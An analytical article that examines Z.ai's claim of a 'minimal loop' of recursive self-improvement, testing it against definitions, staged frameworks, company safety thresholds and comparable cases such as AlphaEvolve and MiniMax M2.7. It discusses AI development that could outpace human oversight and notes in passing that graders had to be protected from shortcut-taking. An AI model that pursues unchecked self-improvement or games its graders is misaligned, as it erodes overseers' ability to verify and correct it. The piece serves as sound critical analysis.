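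*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats Good's idea as a feedback process in the development of technology, which can involve people, many AI agents and automated tests. Good did not require a program to rewrite its own code. Later writers were stricter. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky counted a change as recursive self-improvement only if it expanded the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest version, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself but only after proving that the change is beneficial. In practice, developers test changes instead of proving that they are beneficial, and Z.ai tested its changes too.

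Current definitions mostly keep Yudkowsky's condition. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI system that creates a better AI system, which creates an even better one, and so on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* likewise requires the improved version to make further improvements. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires only that AI help with its own research and development and that the resulting systems be able to help even more. In that definition, "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself.

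Companies disagree about how much human help a system can have and still count as recursively self-improving. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet". OpenAI uses the term more freely. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as saying it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. Tang's position was between these two. He wrote that Z.ai was far from full recursive self-improvement but already had a minimal loop.

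### Four kinds of improvement

Much of the confusion comes from using "recursive self-improvement" for four different things. The most modest is a model correcting its own answer, for example by running a program it has written, seeing an error and fixing it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this a task-local correction because it affects only the task at hand. GLM-5.1's 600 rounds of work on a database were of this kind, since they made the database much faster but did not make the model better at its next job.

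A model can also improve the software around it. *Dalek* (2026) describes an early example called STOP, a program that uses a language model to improve other programs and is then given its own code to improve. The model's weights never change. Over successive rounds, STOP's average performance rose with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, so the recursion helped only when the model was fairly capable. In a later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own code and tests the resulting versions on programming benchmarks. *Dalek* also cites a finding that, with equal budgets for feedback and inference, evolving an agent's software did not consistently beat giving the model more computation per task.

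Helping to train a successor goes further, because training changes the weights. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself". According to Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*, the company had used the model to debug its training runs, manage its deployment and diagnose failures in its evaluations. GLM-5.3 is a comparable example from Z.ai. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the agents that prepared its practice tasks also built the reward signals for some of them. To guard against bad graders, Z.ai counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

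Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense is a series of systems, each better than the last at producing its successor. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test for this, which it calls positive recursive gain. A system must help to produce its successor, and the successor must make a comparable improvement with less work, or a greater one with the same resources. If one model needs 100 days of computing to produce a successor, and the successor needs 80 days to produce an equally large improvement, there is a recursive gain. If the successor needs 120 days, there is no recursive gain, even though every model is better than the one before.

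Chen and colleagues recommend a similar check, the swap test, in which researchers give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare the results on independent tests. Of the 26 studies they found that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four compared the two procedures this way. Most could show that the final system was better, but that doesn't establish that the improvement procedure was better. Z.ai's 3.2-fold gain likewise shows that the serving system improved, but it doesn't show whether the agent got better at improving serving systems.

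### Testing the minimal loop

Tang's argument, as 吕 reports it, has three steps:

1. The model improved the serving system.
2. The serving system runs the model.
3. Therefore a minimal loop of self-improvement exists.

The evidence for the first step is reasonably good, allowing for the engineers' help, and the second step is true. But the conclusion does not follow, because "the model" means GLM-5.3 in the first step and GLM-5.3-Flash in the second, and GLM-5.3 itself does not benefit. The August release text contains the same error.

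Z.ai could still have a loop if GLM-5.3 benefited from the same repairs. The lock repair might help, since it would speed up any mixture-of-experts model that uses the same communication library with separate prefill and decode machines. The rounding repair would not help, because it applies to KDA layers. Raschka lists these layers among the differences between GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2. Z.ai could create a more direct loop by running the Infra Agent on GLM-5.3-Flash, so that the agent's tokens came from the system it was improving.

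Another possible defence is to treat Z.ai's models, staff and machines as one system that improves itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development at this level, and Good's idea allows it. But many other things would then qualify too. Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades. This is a feedback loop, but few people would call it a computer improving itself.

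A larger problem would remain even if a single model had done everything. Faster serving leaves the weights unchanged, so the model produces the same ideas sooner. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, show how such a loop can stop after one round. An optimising compiler makes programs faster, and because it is itself a program, developers routinely use it to compile its own code. The new copy may run faster, which is a real self-improvement, but it applies the same optimisations as the old one. Compiling the code again with the new copy therefore produces an identical copy, with no further gain. The standard build of GCC, a widely used compiler, checks that the two copies match.

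Z.ai's rounding repair is a partial exception because it improved GLM-5.3-Flash's answers on long inputs, but it restored accuracy the model had lost in serving and added no new ability.

The engineers' role is a weaker objection. Der Spiegel (2026) reported the view that current systems fall short of genuine recursive self-improvement because people still decide which code the AI should improve and have to check its work. Anthropic's definition would exclude Z.ai's case for the same reason. But Tang claimed only a minimal loop, and several accounts of such loops allow human involvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks only that researchers specify how much people are involved and where. Huang, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, accepts a loop that is "weak, partial, and heavily supervised", so long as the successor is better at the same kind of work. Under Huang's standard, the engineers'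 supervision would not disqualify Z.ai's case, but the case does not meet the condition about the successor.

### What cheaper inference buys

Tang's best reply is that an agent's ability depends on more than its weights. A model that gets more attempts solves more problems. The agent in the earlier example, which succeeds in a quarter of its independent attempts, has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four. With 3.2 times the throughput, the same chips could run about 12 attempts in the same time, which raises the chance to 97%. Faster inference can also allow more training, since reinforcement learning uses a great deal of inference.

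Whether this would pass the swap test depends on how one measures the budget. If the old and new set-ups each get a million tokens, the same model produces both sets of repairs, so the result is a tie. If each gets the same number of chips for an hour, the new set-up produces 3.2 times as many tokens and will probably find more repairs. Chip time is the fairer measure for a company short of chips, so the reply is a strong one.

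It still needs two things that Z.ai has not shown. The faster system has to generate the agent's tokens, and the published accounts do not report this. Z.ai also has to use the saved capacity to improve its models rather than to serve more customers. Extra attempts have diminishing returns as well. In the example above, the first 3.2-fold gain already raised the success rate to 97%, so a second could add at most three percentage points.

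An Infra Agent could fairly be called a "minimal loop" if it ran on the system it had sped up and used the savings to find further improvements. Z.ai described a useful step towards this in September.

### The five stages in *The Last AI Built by Humans*

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026), a paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua and other institutions, offers a more gradual way to judge the case. It divides progress towards recursive self-improvement into five stages, according to how many of the decisions the AI makes. CNA adds that improvements must outlast a single task and pass to successor systems. The paper is not a response to Z.ai. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* dates its first upload to 10 September, a week before Tang's thread.

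| Stage | What the AI does | Question that tests for it | The Infra Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed | Can it do the work when people supply the method? | Yes |
| 2 | Chooses how to improve | Does it decide which changes to try? | Partly, within goals and limits that engineers set |
| 3 | Decides what new information or experience it needs | Does it find gaps in its own knowledge and fill them? | Little evidence; it learned from existing kernels, but it is unclear who chose them |
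| 4 | Adapts to changes after deployment | Does it keep improving as conditions change? | Not shown; its parameters stayed fixed |
| 5 | Refines the methods of improving AI | Does it change how improvement works, and do successors inherit the change? | No; engineers built the tests it relied on |

The agent is therefore somewhere between the first and second stages. Even this is slightly generous, because the stages describe an AI improving itself, whereas the Infra Agent was improving software for another model.

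A high stage would not prove that the improvements were real, either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates autonomy from strength of evidence and grades the evidence on its own scale. L0 is adaptation within one task, L1 is a lasting gain in capability, L2 is a revised improvement process that later versions inherit, and L3 is a verified gain in the ability to improve. Z.ai's changes last, but most increased speed rather than capability. Only the rounding repair could plausibly count as L1.

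Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. Z.ai's agent enhanced neither its training nor its hardware, though its work was tested on real traffic. Bentley also noted that self-improving programs have existed for decades in fields such as evolutionary computation, which is a good reason not to treat every feedback loop as a milestone. He called the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense", but that is harder to defend now that OpenAI and Anthropic report agents doing a fast-growing share of their research.

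Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, said that the stages describe a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. The division of labour between Z.ai's agent and its engineers fits that description.

### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies also define automated research to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that OpenAI warned in its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, of a model that improves itself and can then make further improvements. Progress could become too fast for people to react. Later frameworks set thresholds for this risk. Companies revise their frameworks often, and the wording here comes from the 2025 editions.

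The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be a superhuman research agent, or improvements as large as a new model generation in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

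Anthropic's policy of the same period set its lower threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in effective training compute, a measure that combines the amount of computing with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years' growth in one year would cross the threshold:

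35 × 35 ≈ 1,200, or roughly 1,000-fold.

Google DeepMind's framework likewise had one threshold for AI progress speeding up substantially and another for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

Z.ai's account comes closest to OpenAI's "High" level. If GLM-5.3 finishes jobs that used to take a group of senior engineers weeks, it is a very capable assistant. But the "High" threshold concerns every researcher in a company, and Z.ai described one project with an unknown number of engineers. The upper thresholds are much further away. A 1,000-fold increase in effective training compute would take about six successive 3.2-fold gains in training within a year. Z.ai reported one 3.2-fold gain, in serving, measured against its own first version.

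Z.ai does not appear to have published a threshold for automated AI research. As Zhipu AI, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which called on companies to publish a framework with risk thresholds by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's 2025 review of such frameworks covered 12 companies, not including Z.ai. Z.ai did delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skills. For AI research, the reports describe an investment goal but no level at which the company would slow down or add safeguards.

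### AlphaEvolve and MiniMax M2.7

Google DeepMind reported a similar result in May 2025 with AlphaEvolve. In this system, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Engineers applied it to a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That speedup reduces the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the kernel must have accounted for roughly 5% of training time.

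One per cent is much less than a 3.2-fold gain, but Google started from code that its engineers had already tuned. AlphaEvolve also comes closer to the strict sense of recursive self-improvement, because the benefit goes into training the model family that generates its ideas. The link is still weak. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said the feedback loop takes months. A cheaper training run also produces a better model only if Google spends the savings on more training or research.

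In March 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax made a bolder claim about its model M2.7 in an article titled *Early Echoes of Self-Evolution*. MiniMax had M2.7 improve a scaffold, the software around a coding agent that controls its tools and instructions. For more than 100 rounds and without human help, the model studied failures, planned a change, edited the scaffold, ran tests, and kept or reversed the change. For instance, it found better settings for generating text and added an instruction that, after fixing a bug, the agent should look for the same bug in other files. MiniMax reported a 30% improvement on its internal tests and said M2.7 could handle 30% to 50% of its reinforcement learning team's workflow.

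Of the three cases, M2.7 comes closest to recursive self-improvement. The scaffold experiment improved performance at programming, the skill a model needs to improve a scaffold. M2.7's work on reinforcement learning could also affect the weights of later models. Z.ai's case is the furthest from recursive self-improvement, though its gain in throughput may well have been worth the most money.

MiniMax's evidence is still weak. If the 30% gain was measured on the same tests used to select the changes, some of it could be luck. If 100 changes had no effect and their scores varied randomly, the best would on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A gain on programming tests also does not show that M2.7 got better at editing scaffolds. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests testing for this kind of improvement by letting a system revise itself once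 with the knowledge it has gained and once with that knowledge frozen, then comparing the successors. For M2.7, that would mean giving two copies the same scaffold, but only one the lessons of the first 100 rounds, and comparing how much each improves it.

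## Whether faster serving can speed up the next model

Z.ai's new serving system did not change its models' parameters, so it can affect the next GLM only indirectly. Faster serving could plausibly speed up reinforcement learning, which uses much of its compute for inference, and the work of agents that help to build models, which also run on inference. The repairs could also become training exercises for a later model.

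### Cheaper rollouts

Each attempt a model makes at a task during reinforcement learning is called a rollout, and producing one takes the same kind of computation as serving a customer. A rollout on a long coding task can run for hours, so rollouts may well take more computation than the training calculations that follow.

Suppose rollouts account for 60% of the cost of training and become three times cheaper. The total cost falls from 1 to

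0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.6,

so the same budget goes 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as far. This is only an illustration, since Z.ai has not published the real share, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Rollouts' share of training cost | How far the budget goes if rollouts are three times cheaper | If rollouts are free |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 times | 1.43 times |
| 60% | 1.67 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times | 10 times |

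The size of the saving is also uncertain, because Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes the serving gain both as a tripling and as a "300% improvement", which strictly means fourfold. A fourfold gain would make the budget in the example go 1.82 times as far.

Extra rollouts also let a model learn from harder tasks. In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts, or rollouts, at one task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that task. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about a 15% chance of including at least one success, and a group of 24 has about a 38% chance.

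Z.ai has been moving from GRPO to a method called SAO. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that SAO trains on rollouts one at a time instead of waiting for a whole batch. A second model, the critic, predicts the reward, and training uses the difference between the predicted and actual rewards. If the critic predicts 0.02, a success scores 0.98 above the prediction and a failure only 0.02 below it. Rare successes therefore still affect training the most, and three times as many rollouts should produce about three times as many of them.

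Serving and training share some software. Z.ai's reinforcement learning framework, slime, generates its rollouts with SGLang, according to GMI Cloud's *GLM-5.3 Ships as the Strongest Coding Model Among Open-Weight Labs* (2026), and the new serving engine also builds on SGLang. An improved kernel could therefore move from serving to training fairly easily if both run on the same chips. But in its interim results, Z.ai describes a transfer in the other direction, with settings and scheduling methods from reinforcement learning carrying over to production serving. Z.ai has not reported that the Infra Agent's repairs made any training run cheaper.

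Whether faster serving can speed up the next model depends partly on whether the chips it frees can be used for training. *GLM-5* describes a training system that generates rollouts and updates the model separately, so that neither has to wait for the other. Suppose 60 chips generate rollouts just fast enough for 40 others to train on them. If each rollout then takes a third of the chip time, the 60 chips produce three times as many as the other 40 can use. Moving about 27 chips to training restores the balance and makes the whole system 1.67 times as fast. If the spare chips can't train, the extra rollouts are useful only to the extent that Z.ai can pick the best of them. Z.ai calls Chinese chips a primary resource for inference and does not say that it trains on them.

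Differences in numerical precision could also reduce the benefit. The serving system works largely in eight bits, while training normally uses finer formats, so the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. If the probabilities differ by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the two probabilities for a 1,000-token text differ by a factor of about 2.7. Developers can correct for the mismatch or discard the rollouts where it is largest, but both use up some of the saving.

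The threefold gain is also measured against Z.ai's first version on Chinese chips. If Z.ai previously generated its rollouts on well-tuned Nvidia GPUs, moving them to the new system might save nothing per token, because Z.ai claims only comparable costs. The benefit would then be that Z.ai could generate more rollouts at the same price per token, on chips it can buy.

The next model will probably resemble GLM-5.3-Flash, which counts in the plan's favour. Z.ai wrote in its interim results that GLM-5.3-Flash had validated a new architecture at medium size, and that the company was building on this to train its next base model. The rounding repair and the faster decode kernel could be useful from the first day of that model's training if it keeps the KDA layers.

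Z.ai has also sped up training directly. GMI Cloud reports that work on slime, including a local storage cache and better scheduling, made reinforcement learning on long coding tasks more than 2.3 times as fast from end to end. That is a bigger gain than the 1.67-fold speedup in the example, and it doesn't depend on an assumption about the share of training time spent on rollouts. If a GLM agent had done most of this work, it would be much better evidence of a loop than the serving work, but GMI Cloud does not credit an agent.

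### Infrastructure work as training material

GLM-5.3 had practised for the Infra Agent's job by finding and fixing slow spots in a training system. It did this in a simulated work environment with tasks to complete. According to GMI Cloud, the environment also contained internal code and the results of past experiments.

Z.ai's research agents based such environments on real jobs that would take senior engineers several days, and gave the tasks hidden information and interdependent steps. SiliconANGLE reports that a "judge agent" then checked that each task was solvable before GLM-5.3 attempted it. Z.ai withheld the reference answers from the makers of the grading programs, which makes a grader less likely to accept only one particular solution. It also searched the records of earlier attempts for shortcuts and closed the ones it found. The remaining graders gave each attempt a reward of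 1 or 0.

The repairs to the serving system could go into the same pipeline. For example, Z.ai could turn the lock that held up cache transfers into a task by restoring the old code, giving the model a few machines and a tool for recording timelines, and asking it to speed up prefill. The grader would reward the model only if the transfers overlapped with other work and the outputs still matched. Z.ai already has these tests because its engineers built them for the Infra Agent.

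The three repairs provide only three tasks, though, and Z.ai says it needs thousands of environments. The rounding repair may also soon lose its value as a task, because it is public and a later model may have read the solution during training. Speed tests also can't share accelerators, since other work on the same chip would distort the timing. If each of 1,000 tasks needed 64 attempts, and each attempt used eight chips for two hours, the total would be about a million chip-hours, or eight and a half days on 5,000 chips.

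There is decent evidence that training in such environments works. GLM-5.3 differs from GLM-5.2 only by about a month of larger-scale post-training, and the completion rate on Z.ai's own coding test rose by more than 50%. The model card for *GLM-5.3* also reports a rise from 31.7 to 39.8 on PostTrainBench, in which an agent must improve a base model by training it further. This score is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, because it suggests that GLM-5.3 is better than GLM-5.2 at one part of making a successor.

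GLM-5.3's scores did not improve on every task. Andon Labs tested it on Vending-Bench 2, a long task outside the focus of Z.ai's training, and GMI Cloud reports that it scored about the same as GLM-5.2 while using half as many tokens. Cheaper rollouts should therefore help mainly with skills for which Z.ai can build environments and reliable graders.

### More computation for agents

Faster serving also lets Z.ai run more agent work for the same money. The interim results include one figure for what the agents save, a 50% cut in the time needed to develop an operator (roughly, a kernel). Z.ai does not say how it measured this or how much of a model's development time goes into kernels.

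The same document calls the speed of building environments the new bottleneck. Agents build them, so cheaper tokens should help, but a rough estimate suggests that tokens may not be what limits this work. Suppose Z.ai wants 10,000 new tasks and checks each with 20 trial attempts of 10 million tokens, mostly input that the agent rereads. That comes to two trillion tokens, which the cluster could process in about five hours at the Ox Alpha preview's rate of about 10 trillion tokens a day. GLM-5.3 would take longer because the preview ran the smaller model. Even so, finding realistic jobs to imitate and confirming that the graders measure the right thing probably take more time than processing the tokens. Z.ai concedes that the pipeline still involves "a considerable amount of human intervention".

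Customers compete for the same capacity. Z.ai reported that token use on its platform had grown more than 40-fold between the start of 2026 and the end of August. At that pace, use triples in about ten weeks:

8 months × ln 3 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 2.4 months.

If growth continued at this rate and Z.ai bought no more chips, customers would have used up the whole threefold gain by late autumn. Their payments could still fund research, but only slowly. Z.ai lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 954 million.

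### The plan and the money behind it

Tang listed "fully self training" as one of four research priorities in an internal memo in July 2026. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that the phrase in the memo meant creating new knowledge by having AI systems play against each other. By 31 August, Z.ai had broadened the meaning. In its interim results, it defined the aim as training each new GLM in environments built by the previous one, and claimed to have early evidence that AI was taking over data, environments and infrastructure.

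In the data part, one model writes solutions and another looks for faults in them. Programs then check the remaining solutions for format and consistency, run the code in a sandbox and have another model assess it, and people inspect samples at the end. The infrastructure part is the work on the serving system. On 31 August, more than two weeks before Tang's thread, Z.ai called this work an early form of recursive self-improvement. It dated it to the first half of 2026, which is odd because GLM-5.3, the model said to have done the work, was released in August. It also wrote that "a large number of engineers still stand in this loop".

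On 13 September Z.ai announced that it had raised about $5 billion. Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* (2026) reports that about $2 billion came from new shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares. Z.ai allocated some 60% of the net proceeds, or about HK$23.5 billion, to its next models and full self-training. According to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, a Chinese technology outlet's report on the stock-exchange filing, this money also covers buying and renting computing power, adapting software to chips, and expanding the systems that serve customers. The filing gives no separate amount for self-training. Z.ai expects to spend all of the proceeds by the end of June 2028.

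Tang published his thread four days after the announcement. Z.ai had already fixed the price of both the shares and the bonds by then, so the thread could not have raised any more money in that round, although its timing looks convenient. 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026) reports that the share sale closed on 16 September and the bond sale on 18 September, so the thread appeared between the two.

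Z.ai will still have an interest in good news after the sale. Its shares had fallen for ten trading days in a row, by 38% in total, according to 李 in *AI大模型概念股｜智譜再配股兼發CB抽水394億元，股價曾插一成可否趁低吸？*. The bonds fall due in September 2027, and investors can convert them at HK$892.50 a share. The shares traded at HK$735.50 at midday on 14 September, so they would have to rise 21% to make conversion worthwhile. If they don't, Z.ai will have to repay 20.14 billion yuan, about 21 times its revenue for the first half of 2026. That is a good reason to want figures from outside the company for claims that bear on future growth, such as the claim that a self-improving loop exists.

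The money also makes the effect of faster serving harder to detect. Sixty per cent of the proceeds is about 20 billion yuan, more than nine times what Z.ai spent on research and development in the first half of the year. If the next GLM is much better, the extra chips could easily explain more of the improvement than the Infra Agent does.

### What repeated rounds would add up to

One threefold gain is useful, but the talk of recursive self-improvement is about what happens when such gains repeat. Suppose each round's gain, measured in logarithms, is half the size of the last. If the first round multiplies throughput by 3, the second multiplies it by √3 ≈ 1.73, the third by 1.32 and the fourth by 1.15. The total approaches

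3^(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 3² = 9.

The process never quite stops, but after four rounds it has already reached about 7.8. More generally, if each round keeps a fraction q of the previous logarithmic gain, the limit is 3^(1 ÷ (1 − q)). With q = 0.8 the limit is 243, so a modest change in how fast the gains fade greatly changes the limit.

If the gains do not shrink from round to round, throughput rises to 3, 9, 27 and then 81 times the starting level, until it reaches the hardware's limit. If Z.ai's first version reached 10% of the chips' maximum throughput, the most it could gain is tenfold, and it would hit that limit in the third round. A model that needs less computation per token can raise the limit, but that takes a new model, not just better serving software.

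These are illustrations, and nobody has measured q for Z.ai's agent. They also cover only serving, which is one part of the cost of making a model. In the earlier example, where rollouts take 60% of the training budget, even a ninefold gain in serving would let the same budget pay for only 2.14 times as much training.

### Whether the gains fade or build up

Researchers have studied the same question for AI development as a whole. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the growth of research effort with the improvement in AI software. Their central quantity, usually written r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Imagine that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research done per day.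 Each further doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, every doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress fades. If r is 1, the pace of doubling stays constant, and if r is 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time. Eth and Davidson argued that the evidence from past research suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

Their conclusion depends on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite answers from two reasonable versions of their model. In one, research labour could substitute for compute, which would let an intelligence explosion continue on existing chips. In the other, which accounted for the growing size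 of frontier experiments, labour and compute were complements, so more labour would help little without more compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their models were doing a fast-growing share of research. Automation is spreading, as one would expect early in a compounding process, but the growth would look similar if each round of improvement were getting harder and the companies were just giving their models more of the work.

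Z.ai faces a shortage of compute in practice. In a South China Morning Post article republished by CNA, Erich Grunewald, a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that American companies still appear several months ahead and have more compute for deployment. He thought Chinese researchers were very good at getting performance out of scarce hardware, but that the shortage still held them back. Scarcity makes a threefold gain in throughput more valuable to Z.ai than to a company that could order three times as many chips. It also leaves fewer chips for the experiments needed to find the next gain. Z.ai has been inconsistent about the shortage. In its interim results, it referred to persistent constraints on the supply of compute, but two weeks later, when it was asking investors for money to spend on compute, it described supply conditions as fairly favourable.

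Experiments take time even when chips are available. Suppose a new version needs ten days of engineering and 20 days of training. An agent that made the engineering ten times faster would cut the cycle from 30 days to 21. If rollouts also needed less compute, and this made training 1.67 times as fast, the cycle would fall to 13 days. The two improvements therefore complement each other, but training would take up about 12 of those 13 days, so further progress by the coding agent would hardly shorten the cycle.

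Checking the model's work may be the hardest limit to remove. Z.ai's management called self-judgment the biggest challenge in having a model fully train itself, according to *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese business outlet 字母榜. The model would have to decide when to stop training and how to correct its own mistakes. The analysis adds that models tend to overrate their own work, and that models trained repeatedly on model-made data can get worse, a problem researchers call model collapse.

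Z.ai's filters are meant to prevent this, but the same filter works less well on harder problems. Suppose it rejects 95% of wrong solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones. If 10% of a model's solutions are wrong, fewer than 1% of the accepted solutions will be wrong. On problems so hard that 90% of the solutions are wrong, a third of the accepted solutions will be wrong. Z.ai expects stronger models to set harder problems and check them more strictly. Its plan works only if the checking improves at least as fast as the problems get harder.

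GMI Cloud's own trial of GLM-5.3 gives some reason for doubt. Roan Weigert had the model build a flight simulator. It wrote 60,000 lines of code but could not see that a texture was wrong, and a second model had to describe screenshots to it. After several hours, its fixes stopped helping. Weigert concluded that the model's strengths were all in generation and its weaknesses all in verification. This was a single informal trial, and much of the trouble arose because GLM-5.3 cannot take in images. Serving software suits the model better, because a test can usually show whether a change is correct and faster.

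Some parts of a self-improvement loop already work with little supervision. 字母榜 reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol did all the post-training for a smaller model, Luna, from vague instructions. It is easier for a model to train a weaker model than a better one, because it can grade the weaker model's work.

Z.ai may also have an advantage in how quickly it releases models, which has little to do with serving speed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates in *GLM-5.3*, his analysis of the model, that Z.ai takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He argues that if self-improvement turns out to need data from users, companies that release quickly could benefit a great deal. The capacity to serve many users cheaply would then matter for training as well. Lambert also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have much better in-house models than Z.ai does,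 and they would use those models for their research.

### GLM-5.4

GLM-5.4 followed in November 2026, and its timing shows no sign of a faster cycle. In September, 陈 (2026) pointed out in *335亿！智谱拿下新融资，押注RSI* that Z.ai had been releasing a new flagship about every two months: GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.1 in April, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. The three intervals between 11 February and 14 August averaged 61 days, while GLM-5.4 came at least 79 days after GLM-5.3.

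A longer gap is not evidence that the loop failed, either. Z.ai may have attempted a bigger improvement, spent longer on safety testing after its experience with GLM-5.3's hacking skills, or given priority to its next base model. Z.ai says that post-training can improve a model only up to a point, after which further progress needs a better base. Scores are also hard to compare over time. Z.ai reported a score of 60 for the GLM series on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late August, but 陈 reported 45 for GLM-5.3 on 13 September, presumably because the index had changed by then.

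The throughput figures that Z.ai published in August and September all describe the same round of work on the serving system. The gain from a second round would have to be measured against the system that the first round produced. Without that figure, it is impossible to tell whether the gains are shrinking, are holding steady or have stopped.
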